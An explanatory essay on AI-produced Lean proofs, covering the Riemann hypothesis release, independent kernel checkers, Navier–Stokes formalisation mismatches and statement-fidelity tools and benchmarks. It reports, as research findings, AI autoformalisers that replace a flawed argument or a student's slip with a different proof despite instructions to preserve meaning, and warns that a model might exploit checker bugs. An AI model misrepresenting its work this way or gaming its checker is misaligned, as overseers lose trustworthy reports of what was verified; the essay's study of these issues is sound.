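Programming languages sort values into types. The number 13 has the type `Nat`, for natural number, and a function that takes a `Nat` cannot be given text. Lean extends this idea to mathematics by treating each statement as a type whose values are its proofs. To prove a statement, an author writes an expression, called a term, of that type. If Lean's logic is consistent, a false statement is a type with no values, so nobody can write a term for it.

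The fact that 7 × 13 = 91 gives a theorem of one line:

```
theorem seven_divides_91 : ∃ k : Nat, 7 * k = 91 := ⟨13, rfl⟩
```

The statement before the `:=` is "there is a natural number *k* such that 7*k* = 91". The proof after it is a pair consisting of the number 13 and a proof that 7 × 13 = 91. The second part is `rfl`, short for reflexivity, which is Lean's proof that a thing equals itself. It works here because 7 × 13 computes to 91. If the first part were 12, the left side would be 84 and Lean would reject the proof.

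The next theorem covers infinitely many cases. It states that the square of an odd number is odd:

```
theorem odd_square (n : Nat) :
    (∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1) → ∃ j, n * n = 2 * j + 1 :=
  fun ⟨k, hk⟩ => ⟨2 * k * k + 2 * k, by rw [hk]; ring⟩
```

A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Here, the function takes a number *k* and a proof, `hk`, that *n* = 2*k* + 1. It returns *j* = 2*k*² + 2*k* and a proof that *n*² = 2*j* + 1. For *n* = 7, *k* is 3 and *j* is 24, so *n*² = 2 × 24 + 1 = 49.

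The algebra at the end comes from `ring`, a small program called a tactic. A tactic builds a term, and nobody has to trust the tactic because Lean's kernel checks that term as strictly as if a person had typed it. The kernel works out the type of each part, confirms that every function receives an argument of the right type, and computes both sides where two expressions must be equal. Its rules contain nothing about primes or geometry. Longer proofs refer to earlier theorems by name, so the kernel can check them one at a time, and the method stays the same however long the library grows.

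### The release of 20 November

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For *s* greater than 1, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. The hypothesis implies the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

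Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. According to Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, he made it with Claude, and it consisted of 175,187 Lean files with 17,374,215 lines. A four-page note was the only other document. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the files contain about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. Alpöge decided against publishing a prose version drafted with Claude, which had passed 250,000 pages.

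The library ends in five theorems. One is the Riemann hypothesis, and the other four concern Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

### Four questions for a Lean proof

Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had explained how to judge such a release in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog. OpenAI had just published 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises the questions that Buzzard wants people to ask:

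1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the proof rely on a bug in Lean's kernel?

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gave the answers a day after the release. Mathlib, the main shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a formal statement named `RiemannHypothesis`. In words, it is that if zeta is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The Lean code writes those negative numbers as −2(*n* + 1), where *n* is a natural number. The statement excludes 1 because zeta is infinite there, but Lean requires every function to have a value at every input.

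Small details matter in such definitions. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis handles this convention correctly by using *n* + 1. The statement predates the proof by more than a year, so Alpöge and Claude had no chance to choose a convenient wording. Specialists had also already worked with the definitions. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the statement together with a proof of Dirichlet's theorem on primes in sequences like the one above, which would have been hard to obtain from badly wrong definitions.

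The statements of some other results are harder to check. When the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the statement alone depended on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in a library that AI had written. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the most exotic groups.

Compiling the code requires little judgement, but it needs a large computer. Buzzard's machine had run out of memory on an earlier formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores. For the Riemann hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the library without errors and obtained the same exported proof.

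A library can compile without proving the intended theorem. Somewhere in 17 million lines, an author could define a second `RiemannHypothesis` that is true by definition and prove that instead, and the last line would still look correct. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a short file that imports only Mathlib and states the theorem without a proof. Two independent programs, `comparator` and a mode of the checker con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is that statement. Sutherland (2026) adds in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Mathlib files in the build were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

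### Checking the checker

A bug in the kernel was a realistic worry. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about repeating a simple rule on whole numbers. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the kernel failed to check one argument in an unusual kind of definition, which made it possible to prove a contradiction. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after the bug was reported.

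An independent checker should have caught this, and the main one, nanoda, did inspect the place that the official kernel skipped. But the false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, which had a different bug, since fixed. De Moura concludes that independent checking still works if people keep every checker up to date. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being explicitly asked to. Even so, it would be unwise to assume that a model will not exploit bugs in the software that checks its output.

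Breitner's own response was con-leche, a checker that comes with a mathematical proof. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, this proof establishes that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Mathematicians can therefore read the accepted theorems as true statements about certain sets, so con-leche cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory is itself inconsistent.

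Two gaps remain. The official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche, which is slightly circular, and a bug in the compiler could still make con-leche give a wrong result. To reduce the second risk, Breitner used AI to translate the checker into the programming language Rust, producing con-ron, and proved that con-ron follows the same algorithm.

Running 80 threads, nanoda accepted the exported proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 28 minutes, while con-leche took just over three minutes with 64 threads. The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean had at first stopped without accepting or rejecting the proof, because they did not support one kind of definition in it. Sutherland's successful run used a newer version of con-leche.

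The joint statement of 21 November also lists the official kernel among the checkers of the exported proof. According to Maier, the kernel was still checking that export on the morning of 22 November, although it had already accepted all the compiled files one by one. The communities may have announced this check slightly early, but no checker had rejected the proof.

### Rubinstein's checks and a shorter proof

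Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks on the university's servers and published the scripts. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also covers a second proof of the same five theorems. Luke Sernau posted it on 25 November, after rewriting the original with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude. It has a readable edition of about 300,000 lines and a compact one, which Rubinstein checked:

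| | Original proof | Compact edition |
|---|---|---|
| Lines | 17,374,215 | 112,827, of which about 76,000 are code |
| Files (modules) that compiled | 175,187 of 175,187 | 794 of 794 |
| Modules the official kernel accepted | 175,187 | 794 |
| Assumptions | Lean's three standard axioms | The same three |
| Other checkers Rubinstein ran | nanoda | nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche, con-ron |

Nanoda checked the 1,484,729 declarations (definitions, theorems and the like) on which the original's five theorems depend and found no errors. The program that compares the statements ran for five hours on the compact edition and ended with six kernels accepting it, counting two variants of Lean's own. Any remaining doubt about the original matters much less because the compact edition proves the same statements and is about 150 times shorter.

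Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic, and Claude also wrote most of con-leche, so a sceptic might object that Claude helped check its own work. But Chris Bailey wrote nanoda and Mario Carneiro wrote lean4lean, and anyone can type the commands without Claude's help. Sutherland's instructions require a 7.7-gigabyte download and about 100 gigabytes of memory, or about 50 with con-leche alone.

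### A proof that needs no trust in its author

This trace is valid in the sense used for other traces, and anyone can check this without knowing anything about Claude. The theorem would be just as secure even if Claude had guessed, copied, or misunderstood its own argument. In *We have proof automation now*, Langley (2026) makes the same point about software in general, that once the statement is correct, in theory only the existence of a proof matters, not its contents.

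In a manuscript dated the day of the release, J. L. Nielsen argues that the proof is invalid because some of the conditions in it are trivially true. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) examines this objection using an independent build of the library and an audit of its dependencies. Suppose a lemma establishes that some lattice (a regular grid of points) is "good", but every lattice fits the definition of "good". The lemma is then worthless. But if a later step needs a real property of the lattice, the kernel will reject that step unless the property is established elsewhere. A trivial condition would do damage only in the final statement, which comes from Mathlib.

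### What nobody recorded

The Lean files don't show how Claude found the proof. They contain finished terms, without the failed attempts or the reasons for choosing one approach over another. Sernau's version proves the same theorems with far less text, which means that much of the original must reflect how it happened to be written, and a reader cannot tell which parts do.

Alpöge writes in his note that he started from a method Sergei Stepanov had used on a simpler relative of the problem. Stepanov's method relies on polynomials that are zero many times over at the same point, as (*x* − 2)³ is at 2, but whole numbers have no obvious counterpart. He credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating the repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another in a different setting. Claude suggested a chain of about √*X* lifts for a sum over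 primes up to *X*.

Nobody has published a causal account of why Claude suggested that length. The note gives a timeline of the discovery, from 6 October to 16 November, but Claude compiled it afterwards, and Alpöge warns that he is paraphrasing parts he does not understand well. The timeline is a model's after-the-fact explanation, like the one Claude gave for adding 36 and 59, but here researchers have no internal measurements to compare it with.

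### Attempts to explain the proof

Mathematicians have made faster progress explaining why the theorem is true. Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into 14 components and three stages.

The hard stage produces an upper bound on a weighted sum over the primes up to *x*. Throughout certain ranges of *x* that lie arbitrarily far out, the sum is at most roughly *x*^(1/2), with an exponent that can be as close to 1/2 as one likes. This stage uses the theta lifts, along with much of modern number theory.

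The second stage uses the bound to rule out zeros with a real part above 1/2. Each zero of the zeta function contributes a wave to the sum, and a zero with real part 0.7 would contribute one of height about *x*^0.7. At *x* = 10²⁰ that height is about 10¹⁴, while the bound is only a little more than 10¹⁰. A wave that large would eventually make the sum exceed the bound.

The last stage uses an old symmetry in which the zeros, apart from those at −2, −4 and so on, come in pairs whose real parts add up to 1. A zero with real part 0.3, for example, would have a partner with real part 0.7. Since no zeros lie to the right of 1/2, none of the paired zeros lie to the left either.

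This outline is easy to follow, but it leaves out almost everything that makes the bound true. Two other accounts leave unproved the step where people most need help. Rubinstein's guide, a working draft of 265 pages, deduces the Riemann hypothesis from the bound and reduces the bound to thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but does not derive a key arithmetic estimate.

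*On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) goes furthest, setting out the whole argument, including the bound, in more than 550 pages. It follows Sernau's shorter arrangement and uses results from the mathematical literature and no part of the Lean code. The proof has certainly attracted interest. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about it.

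Only two weeks have passed since the release, and Torres reports that Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. It may take less time, given how much shorter the proof became in five days. But a shorter proof is not necessarily clearer, and a person could read every line of Sernau's compact edition without seeing why the chain of lifts works.

### The four-colour theorem and the social process

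Mathematicians argued about proofs that nobody can read long before language models existed. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to a finite list of configurations and used a computer to check them, because no person could check them by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that accepting such a proof brought an empirical element into mathematics, since belief in the theorem now depended partly on a machine having worked properly.

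Fukui describes a later answer to this objection. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the four colour theorem in the proof assistant Coq. People then had to trust only Coq's kernel, a small general checker also used for other proofs, instead of a program written for this one problem. Tymoczko would still be right that the machine has to work properly, but using several independent checkers leaves little reason to worry about that. People could still object that a long list of cases does not explain why four colours are enough.

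Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made a broader argument in 1979, aimed at computer scientists who hoped to prove programs correct. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use it, and that formal derivation plays little part. They concluded that formal verification could never play the role in programming that proofs play in mathematics.

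The Riemann case contradicts part of this. The communities declared full confidence in the proof after a day, before anyone had understood it, let alone taught it. Fukui thinks De Millo and colleagues were right that acceptance is social but wrong about what form the social process would take. Dozens of people took part by compiling files, comparing statements and running checkers. People simplified the proof and lectured on it after the question of its truth had been settled.

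Their argument is stronger for the statement than for the proof. A kernel cannot check whether Mathlib's definition of the zeta function is the one mathematicians mean. People trust the definition because experts have read it and others have built theorems on it, which is very close to the process that De Millo and colleagues described.

### Is checking enough?

William Thurston argued in the 1990s that mathematicians produce human understanding, and that the reliability of their subject does not come mainly from formal checking. If he is right that their job is to produce understanding, a proof that nobody can explain completes only part of it. Maier takes the same view of the Riemann proof. According to Torres, Terence Tao ranked the proof as the least "digested" of three results announced on 20 November because it existed only in Lean.

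Thurston's second point now looks weaker. On the same day as Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted another proposed proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a 940-page work that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad, a number theorist, had already spent months on the manuscript. Some eight hours after posting it, Vakil noted that readers using AI models had reported problems in it. Referees for an earlier computer-assisted proof, of the densest way to stack spheres, gave up after years of work and said they were only "99% certain". Expert reading of a very long argument is slow and misses errors, and it would be a poor substitute for the kernel.

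Checking can also lead to understanding. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, believed he had proved that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A referee declined to look for the mistake and suggested formalising the argument in Lean. AI agents did most of the typing, but Fukui still had to state the last step as a separate claim, and then saw that the manuscript contained no proof of it. Formalisation went better for Peter Scholze, who was unsure about one of his own theorems. A team led by Johan Commelin used Lean as a guide to verify and simplify his proof without fully understanding it, according to a presentation by Lean (2026).

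That benefit depends on people taking part in the formalising. Claude produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand* reports that Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to do the same work, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. Experts already understood a proof of Fermat's theorem, but the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis came before any proof that experts understood.

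How much this matters depends on what a person wants to do with the theorem. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and their authors can now drop the assumption without knowing how the proof works. The five theorems cover the zeta function and Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians expect the same pattern in broader families, but someone who wants to extend the method to them can't tell from a list of accepted declarations which ideas would carry over.

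For that purpose they need an account such as Liu's, which Lean's check does not cover. The kernel accepted Alpöge's terms and Sernau's, but Liu's 550 pages are a separate argument in ordinary mathematical prose. If that argument contains a mistake, the Riemann hypothesis will still be true, but a reader will have learned the wrong reason for it.

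## The Navier–Stokes proof: a checked version that differs from the written paper

In autoformalisation, an AI system translates ordinary mathematical text into a formal language such as Lean. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes what happened when a user gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem with a false proof and asked for the argument in Lean.

The theorem states that *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. According to the false proof, −1 is a double root and 1 a single root, so

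*p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)²

and neither factor is negative for the values in question. Both claims fail at *x* = 0. There *p*(*x*) is 1, but the product is −1, and so is the factor *x* − 1. The roots are right, but the proof has squared the wrong factor. The correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). A square is never negative, and *x* + 1 is not negative when *x* is at least −1, so the theorem follows.

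Astra returned a proof based on the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted it. The user could now truthfully say that a machine had checked the theorem, but listeners might take this as support for the written proof, which is wrong at every step.

Bastounis and colleagues trace the problem to the usual procedure, in which the model writes a candidate proof, Lean checks it, and the model revises it until Lean accepts it. Lean tests only whether the candidate proves the theorem. A faithful translation of a wrong proof can never pass, so the model can get a proof accepted only by replacing the argument.

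*LeanSide* (2026), a study of a system that uses Lean to check students' proofs, measured how often this happens. Experts judged that the system had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a transpose so that the dimensions of two matrices no longer matched. The Lean version would not compile with the slip in it, so the system corrected it, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong.

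Correct arguments can also change when they are formalized. In another exchange, the user wanted to show that if *A* is a symmetric matrix, the diagonal entries of *A*² have a non-negative sum. The user rewrote the matrix in terms of its eigenvalues and added up their squares. Astra's Lean proof instead added up the squares of the original entries. Both methods give 18 for the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 3), and both proofs are valid, but Lean checked only Astra's.

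### A paper and a library

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize problems is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that it can, for a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force. About 10,000 AI agents working together found the argument 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then produced and verified a Lean version in 17 hours.

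The written paper has 166 pages. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, uses the rule of thumb that formalising a page of an undergraduate textbook by hand takes 40 hours. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, formalising the written paper by hand would take 132,800 hours. The factor of 20 is a guess, but people would still be far slower than machines if it were much smaller.

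The Lean library ends in two theorems, which OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* summarises in words. One is that in ordinary space, for every positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for all time. The other is a similar result for flows that repeat periodically. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Bastounis and colleagues do not dispute this, but they asked whether the check also covers the paper and found two estimates that it does not cover.

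### Four derivatives or five

The first is in Lemma 8.6. It concerns a smooth pattern *F* on a tile that repeats in both directions. The task is to find another pattern, φ, whose rate of change in one fixed direction is *F*. The lemma limits how large φ and its derivatives (its rates of change, their rates of change, and so on) can be:

| | Limit on φ and its first *m* derivatives |
|---|---|
| Paper | A constant times the largest value among *F* and its first *m* + 4 derivatives |
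| Lean | A constant times the largest value among *F* and its first *m* + 5 derivatives |

The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves. Any such pattern is a sum of waves, and finding φ means dividing each wave by a number that may be close to zero. This can magnify a wave of frequency *k* by a factor of roughly *k*. But each derivative of *F* whose size has a known limit means the high-frequency waves must be smaller by another factor of *k*.

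When *m* = 0, four derivatives are enough. With four, the waves in *F* shrink like 1/*k*⁴, so those in φ shrink like 1/*k*³. Roughly *k* waves have a frequency near *k*, so their combined size is about 1/*k*², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ⋯ is finite. The Lean proof uses a sum in which the waves of φ shrink like 1/*k*⁴, which requires a fifth derivative.

Lean's version is weaker than the paper's because it uses five derivatives instead of four. For a wave that repeats 1,000 times across the tile, each derivative multiplies the height by about 6,300, so a limit based on the fifth derivative can be thousands of times looser than one based on the fourth. This doesn't weaken the final theorem, because *F* has derivatives of every order and five are enough for the Lean proof. The paper's reasoning for four also looks sound, but Lean has not checked it, so a mathematician who used the four-derivative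 estimate could not cite the library in support.

### A different bound from a different argument

The other mismatch, in equation 10.19, is larger. This equation is part of a proof that two solutions of a problem constructed in the paper have the same velocity. The proof considers the difference between them in a ball of radius *R* with a gradual edge, and needs to limit the effect of pressure at that edge. Let *B* measure the size of the velocity difference, and let *A* measure how sharply the difference varies from place to place. With *C* standing for a constant, the limits are:

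Paper: (*C* ÷ *R*) × [(*B* + 1)*B*^(1/2) + *R*^(−3/4)*B*^(3/4)]

Lean: *C* × [(*B*^(1/2) + 1)(*A* ÷ *R* + 1 ÷ *R*²) + *R*^(−7/4)*B*^(3/4)]

The last terms are equal once *C* ÷ *R* is multiplied out, but only Lean's limit depends on *A*. Suppose *R* is 100, *B* is 1 and both versions use the same constants. The paper's limit is then about 0.02*C*, whatever *A* is. Lean's is also about 0.02*C* if *A* is 1, but it rises to about *C* if *A* is 50. Another inequality in the paper limits *B* in terms of *A*, but removing *A* from Lean's limit would require one that limits *A* in terms of *B*.

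*A* appears because the Lean proof handles pressure differently from the paper. Pressure depends on velocity through an operation called the Riesz transform, and the paper cites a published theorem that limits the size of the operation's results. The Lean proof instead uses an easier fact about the operation, together with an inequality that limits the size of a function by the size of its derivative, and this introduces *A*. Astra may have chosen this approach because a Lean proof cannot rely on a citation. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, since it holds at every moment and the paper's holds at almost every moment.

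Bastounis and colleagues gave Astra both passages and asked it to find discrepancies. It answered in just over three minutes each time. Astra had also produced the Lean version, and it could evidently find departures from the paper when someone asked about a specific passage. Confirming the discrepancies by hand was slow and delicate, and the researchers expect there are more.

### The theorem stands

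Neither mismatch casts doubt on the breakdown of Navier–Stokes solutions. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, and they do not claim that the written paper is wrong. They object that people may treat the paper as checked when it still needs ordinary refereeing.

They also write that autoformalisation "may offer no confidence" in the original argument. The cubic shows that this is a fair general warning, but it seems too strong for this paper. Lean has established the paper's conclusion, and a checked estimate with five derivatives makes a four-derivative estimate more believable. This is some evidence for the paper, though it falls well short of proving that each lemma is right.

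One remedy would be to replace the original paper with a model's English translation of the Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues object that somebody would have to check this translation too, since Lean cannot check English prose.

Even if the checked proof and the written paper matched perfectly, neither would show how the proof was found. OpenAI reports that the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages on the way to it. Reading one message every ten seconds, without a break, would take a person more than ten months.

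The Lean proofs may not be a good guide to which steps matter. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics with Mathlib. An intermediate claim normally shortens a proof, because the author proves it once and uses it several times. But 40% of OpenAI's proofs were longer with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in Mathlib.

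### When the formal statement misses the claim

So far the formal statement has been right, and only the proof has differed from the written one. A wrong statement is more serious, because the machine has then checked a different theorem. A formal statement has statement fidelity when it means the same thing as the claim it is supposed to express.

One example is Buzzard's false version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which lets the numbers be zero. Klowden and Tao (2026) warn in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that a model working from such a version could produce a formally certified proof that the theorem is false.

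Other errors come from the way Lean reads an expression. If nobody specifies the type of number in "3/2", Lean takes it as whole-number division and gets 1. Yanahama and Sannai (2026), in *Lean Atlas*, use this example to illustrate what they call semantic hallucination, a formalisation that compiles but means something else. Expressions that mathematicians call undefined also have default values in Lean:

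| Expression | Usual meaning | Value in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| 3/2, read as natural numbers | 1.5 | 1 |
| 12^(1/7), with 1/7 read as natural numbers | About 1.43 | 1 |
| 2 − 3, in natural numbers | −1 | 0 |
| 2/0 | Undefined | 0 |
| √−1, in real numbers | Undefined | 0 |
| Least member of an empty set of natural numbers | Undefined | 0 |

The error with 12^(1/7) occurred in a real session, when an AI agent was working on an algorithm for multiplying integers.

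Bastounis and colleagues show how a default value can hide the fact that a claim is meaningless. Suppose a textbook defines *n* as the least natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers, sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1), and states that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. No such *n* exists, because every natural number is the sum of itself and 0. In Lean, the least element of an empty set of natural numbers defaults to 0, so *n* becomes 0 and *r* becomes 1. Lean then accepts the equation as 4 = 1 + 2 + 1, without warning that no such *n* exists.

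Such faults are common enough to affect published tests of AI provers. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five collections of Lean problems, about 10,000 problems counting repeats. The checks raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases they proved that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample to a supposed theorem.

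A flawed statement can make a prover look worse or better than it is. Two models solved none of 20 problems that had proven faults and were impossible as written. After researchers corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two. By contrast, a flaw made the AI system Aristotle look better when it solved a formal version of a Paul Erdős problem that was weaker than Erdős had intended. Nobody noticed the difference until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

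Meta's attempt to formalise 26 textbooks went wrong on a larger scale. The company announced about 45,000 verified Lean declarations in the spring of 2026. It said it had formalised 56% of the target statements in one book, but Bastounis and colleagues report that a member of the Lean community examined that book and could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error. Meta had used other AI systems for most of its checks that the formal statements matched the textbooks.

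### Two scores for one theorem

Mickus and Petkevičius (2026), in *ProofVMM*, propose giving each theorem two scores instead of calling it "verified". The technical level describes the state of the proof:

- Level 0: the claim and its proof exist only in ordinary prose.
- Level 1: the formal statement compiles, but its proof is missing.
- Level 2: the main proof is written, but it relies on unproved parts or has failed certain technical requirements.
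- Level 3: the kernel has accepted the whole proof, which uses only Lean's standard axioms.
- Level 4: the proof also meets Mathlib's standards, and the library's maintainers have reviewed it.

The credited level cannot exceed the technical level, and it also depends on how the formal statement compares with the original claim. A faithful statement can keep its full technical level. A special case can get at most level 2. A statement that is weaker in other ways, or concerns something else, gets level 0.

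Mickus and Petkevičius illustrate this with the inequality √(*ab*) ≤ (*a* + *b*)/2, which holds for all non-negative *a* and *b*. Suppose a model formalises it only for numbers greater than or equal to 1. A complete proof of this version reaches technical level 3 but is credited at level 0, because the statement does not cover pairs such as 1/4 and 1. If the statement is faithful and the proof is complete, nobody has to audit its lemmas, just as a trivial lemma could not invalidate the Riemann proof.

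They applied the scores to ten projects in a collaborative campaign to find faster ways of multiplying large integers:

| Projects | Status on the platform | Technical level | Credited level | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Proved | 3 | 3 | The general claim is proved |
| 2 | Proved | 3 | 2 | The proof covers only fixed numerical cases |
| 2 | Open | 2 | 2 | One part is unproved |
| 3 | Open | 1 or 2 | 0 | The target omits assumptions in the original proposal |

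Only three of the five projects marked "Proved" had therefore established their full claims. The three zeros at the bottom were given because the targets are stronger than the proposals they came from, and the proposals do not support them. A proof of such a target would be more than enough to establish the proposal, and no false certificate is involved.

The campaign's own progress count looked much better, with 254 of 289 entries marked "Proved". But an entry can be true without helping to prove the target. In a session one of the researchers ran with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the platform accepted 21 theorems, none of which lay on a path to the open goal. Two were about a data layout the project did not use.

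One person made all these fidelity judgements, for one campaign, so it is unclear how much a second auditor would agree. The researchers also relied on the platform's report that the proofs had passed Lean.

### Can a model judge fidelity?

Models now formalise more than a human auditor can read. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on 227 graduate-level statements in which an agent based on GPT-5.2 wrote Lean code that compiled for 87.2% of the statements but was faithful for only 57.7%. The obvious response is to have another model compare each statement with its Lean version.

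Venturim, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *What Has Actually Been Proved?*, tested two models as judges on 98 definitions and results from three papers. One difficult case was a theorem that promised a single constant for all sets of numbers. The Lean version let the constant change from one set to the next, which is a much weaker promise. Overall, the models' verdicts led to the right classification for about 92% of the items, but they erred in opposite directions:

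| Judge | "Formalised" verdicts that were wrong | Faithfully formalised items it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17.9% | 85.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 52.4% |

GPT-6 Sol rejected some faithful statements over differences that the human annotators thought immaterial, such as a rounded threshold. An auditor would rather spend time on these false alarms than risk a false approval going unnoticed. These percentages are rough because only seven of the 98 items were fully formalised, and each model judged them three times.

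Ammanamanchi and colleagues found many more false alarms when they asked GPT-5.2 to look for specific kinds of error. It caught 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. *Formal-Informal Mathematical Alignment through and beyond Human Annotations* (2026) reports better results for exact matches with the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry. The model reported 16 exact matches that were missing from the human labels, and a manual review confirmed 14 of them.

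Lean itself can provide some help. ProofPatch, a tool built by Che and colleagues, changes a statement slightly and tests the result. In their example, a function forces a number *x* into the interval from *lo* to *hi*, and a theorem states that the result never exceeds *hi*, assuming that *lo* is no greater than *hi*. When a reviewer removes this assumption, the tool finds a counterexample. With *lo* = 1, *hi* = 0 and *x* = 1, the function returns 1, which exceeds *hi*, so the assumption is necessary. If the original proof had still worked without it, the reviewer would have asked why it was there. In a test on 1,527 statements already labelled faithful or unfaithful, between 88% and 96% of those flagged on such evidence were unfaithful. These percentages don't measure how many unfaithful statements the tool missed, and a statement can pass every test and still be about the wrong thing.

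### The impossibility theorem

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no future system can solve the problem completely. They generalise the textbook's missing number using a numbered list of all polynomials with whole-number coefficients in *n* and nine other variables. For each polynomial, the textbook defines a number as the least *n* for which the polynomial cannot equal zero, whatever natural numbers replace the other variables. It then makes the same remark about (*r* + 1)².

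A trustworthy translator, as they define it, must translate the remark if the number exists and refuse if it does not. It therefore has to decide which is the case for every entry on the list. Their proof that no program can do this has three steps:

1. For any computer program, work on Hilbert's tenth problem supplies a polynomial that can equal zero for a given *n* exactly when the program eventually stops on input *n*.
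2. For such a polynomial, the textbook's number exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input.
3. No method can decide, for every program, whether there is such an input.

The third step is a known result, and it holds even if we have a device that can always tell whether a program stops on a given input. We could use the device to test the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, but if the program stops on all of them, the search for an exception never ends.

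Adding more layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition makes the question even harder, with no upper limit. Bastounis and colleagues summarise the result informally by calling faithful autoformalisation "harder than any computational problem".

The theorem is correct, but the summary suggests more than the theorem proves. The theorem rules out only a translator that answers every case on an infinite list without error. It does not rule out one that may reply "I cannot tell", and Bastounis and colleagues accept that a system could have to leave many cases unresolved. The limit would also apply to any fixed procedure that people followed, yet mathematicians can read one another's papers.

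Much of the difficulty is also in the mathematics rather than the translation. A translator can write two formal statements, one that the textbook's number exists and one that the remark holds for it if it does. Together these preserve what the book says, even if the translator doesn't know whether the first is true. Mathlib, for example, contained a faithful statement of the Riemann hypothesis for more than a year without a proof. Bastounis and colleagues make the task harder by requiring the translator to determine whether the number exists before translating.

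### One statement at a time

Even when no general method can settle every case, a person can still settle a particular one. No program can decide for every program whether it stops, but programmers routinely show that a particular program does. Similarly, anyone can see that *n* = *n* + 0 and that the textbook's number therefore does not exist. In the Lean version, only a reader who does not know the default value for an empty set would miss this.

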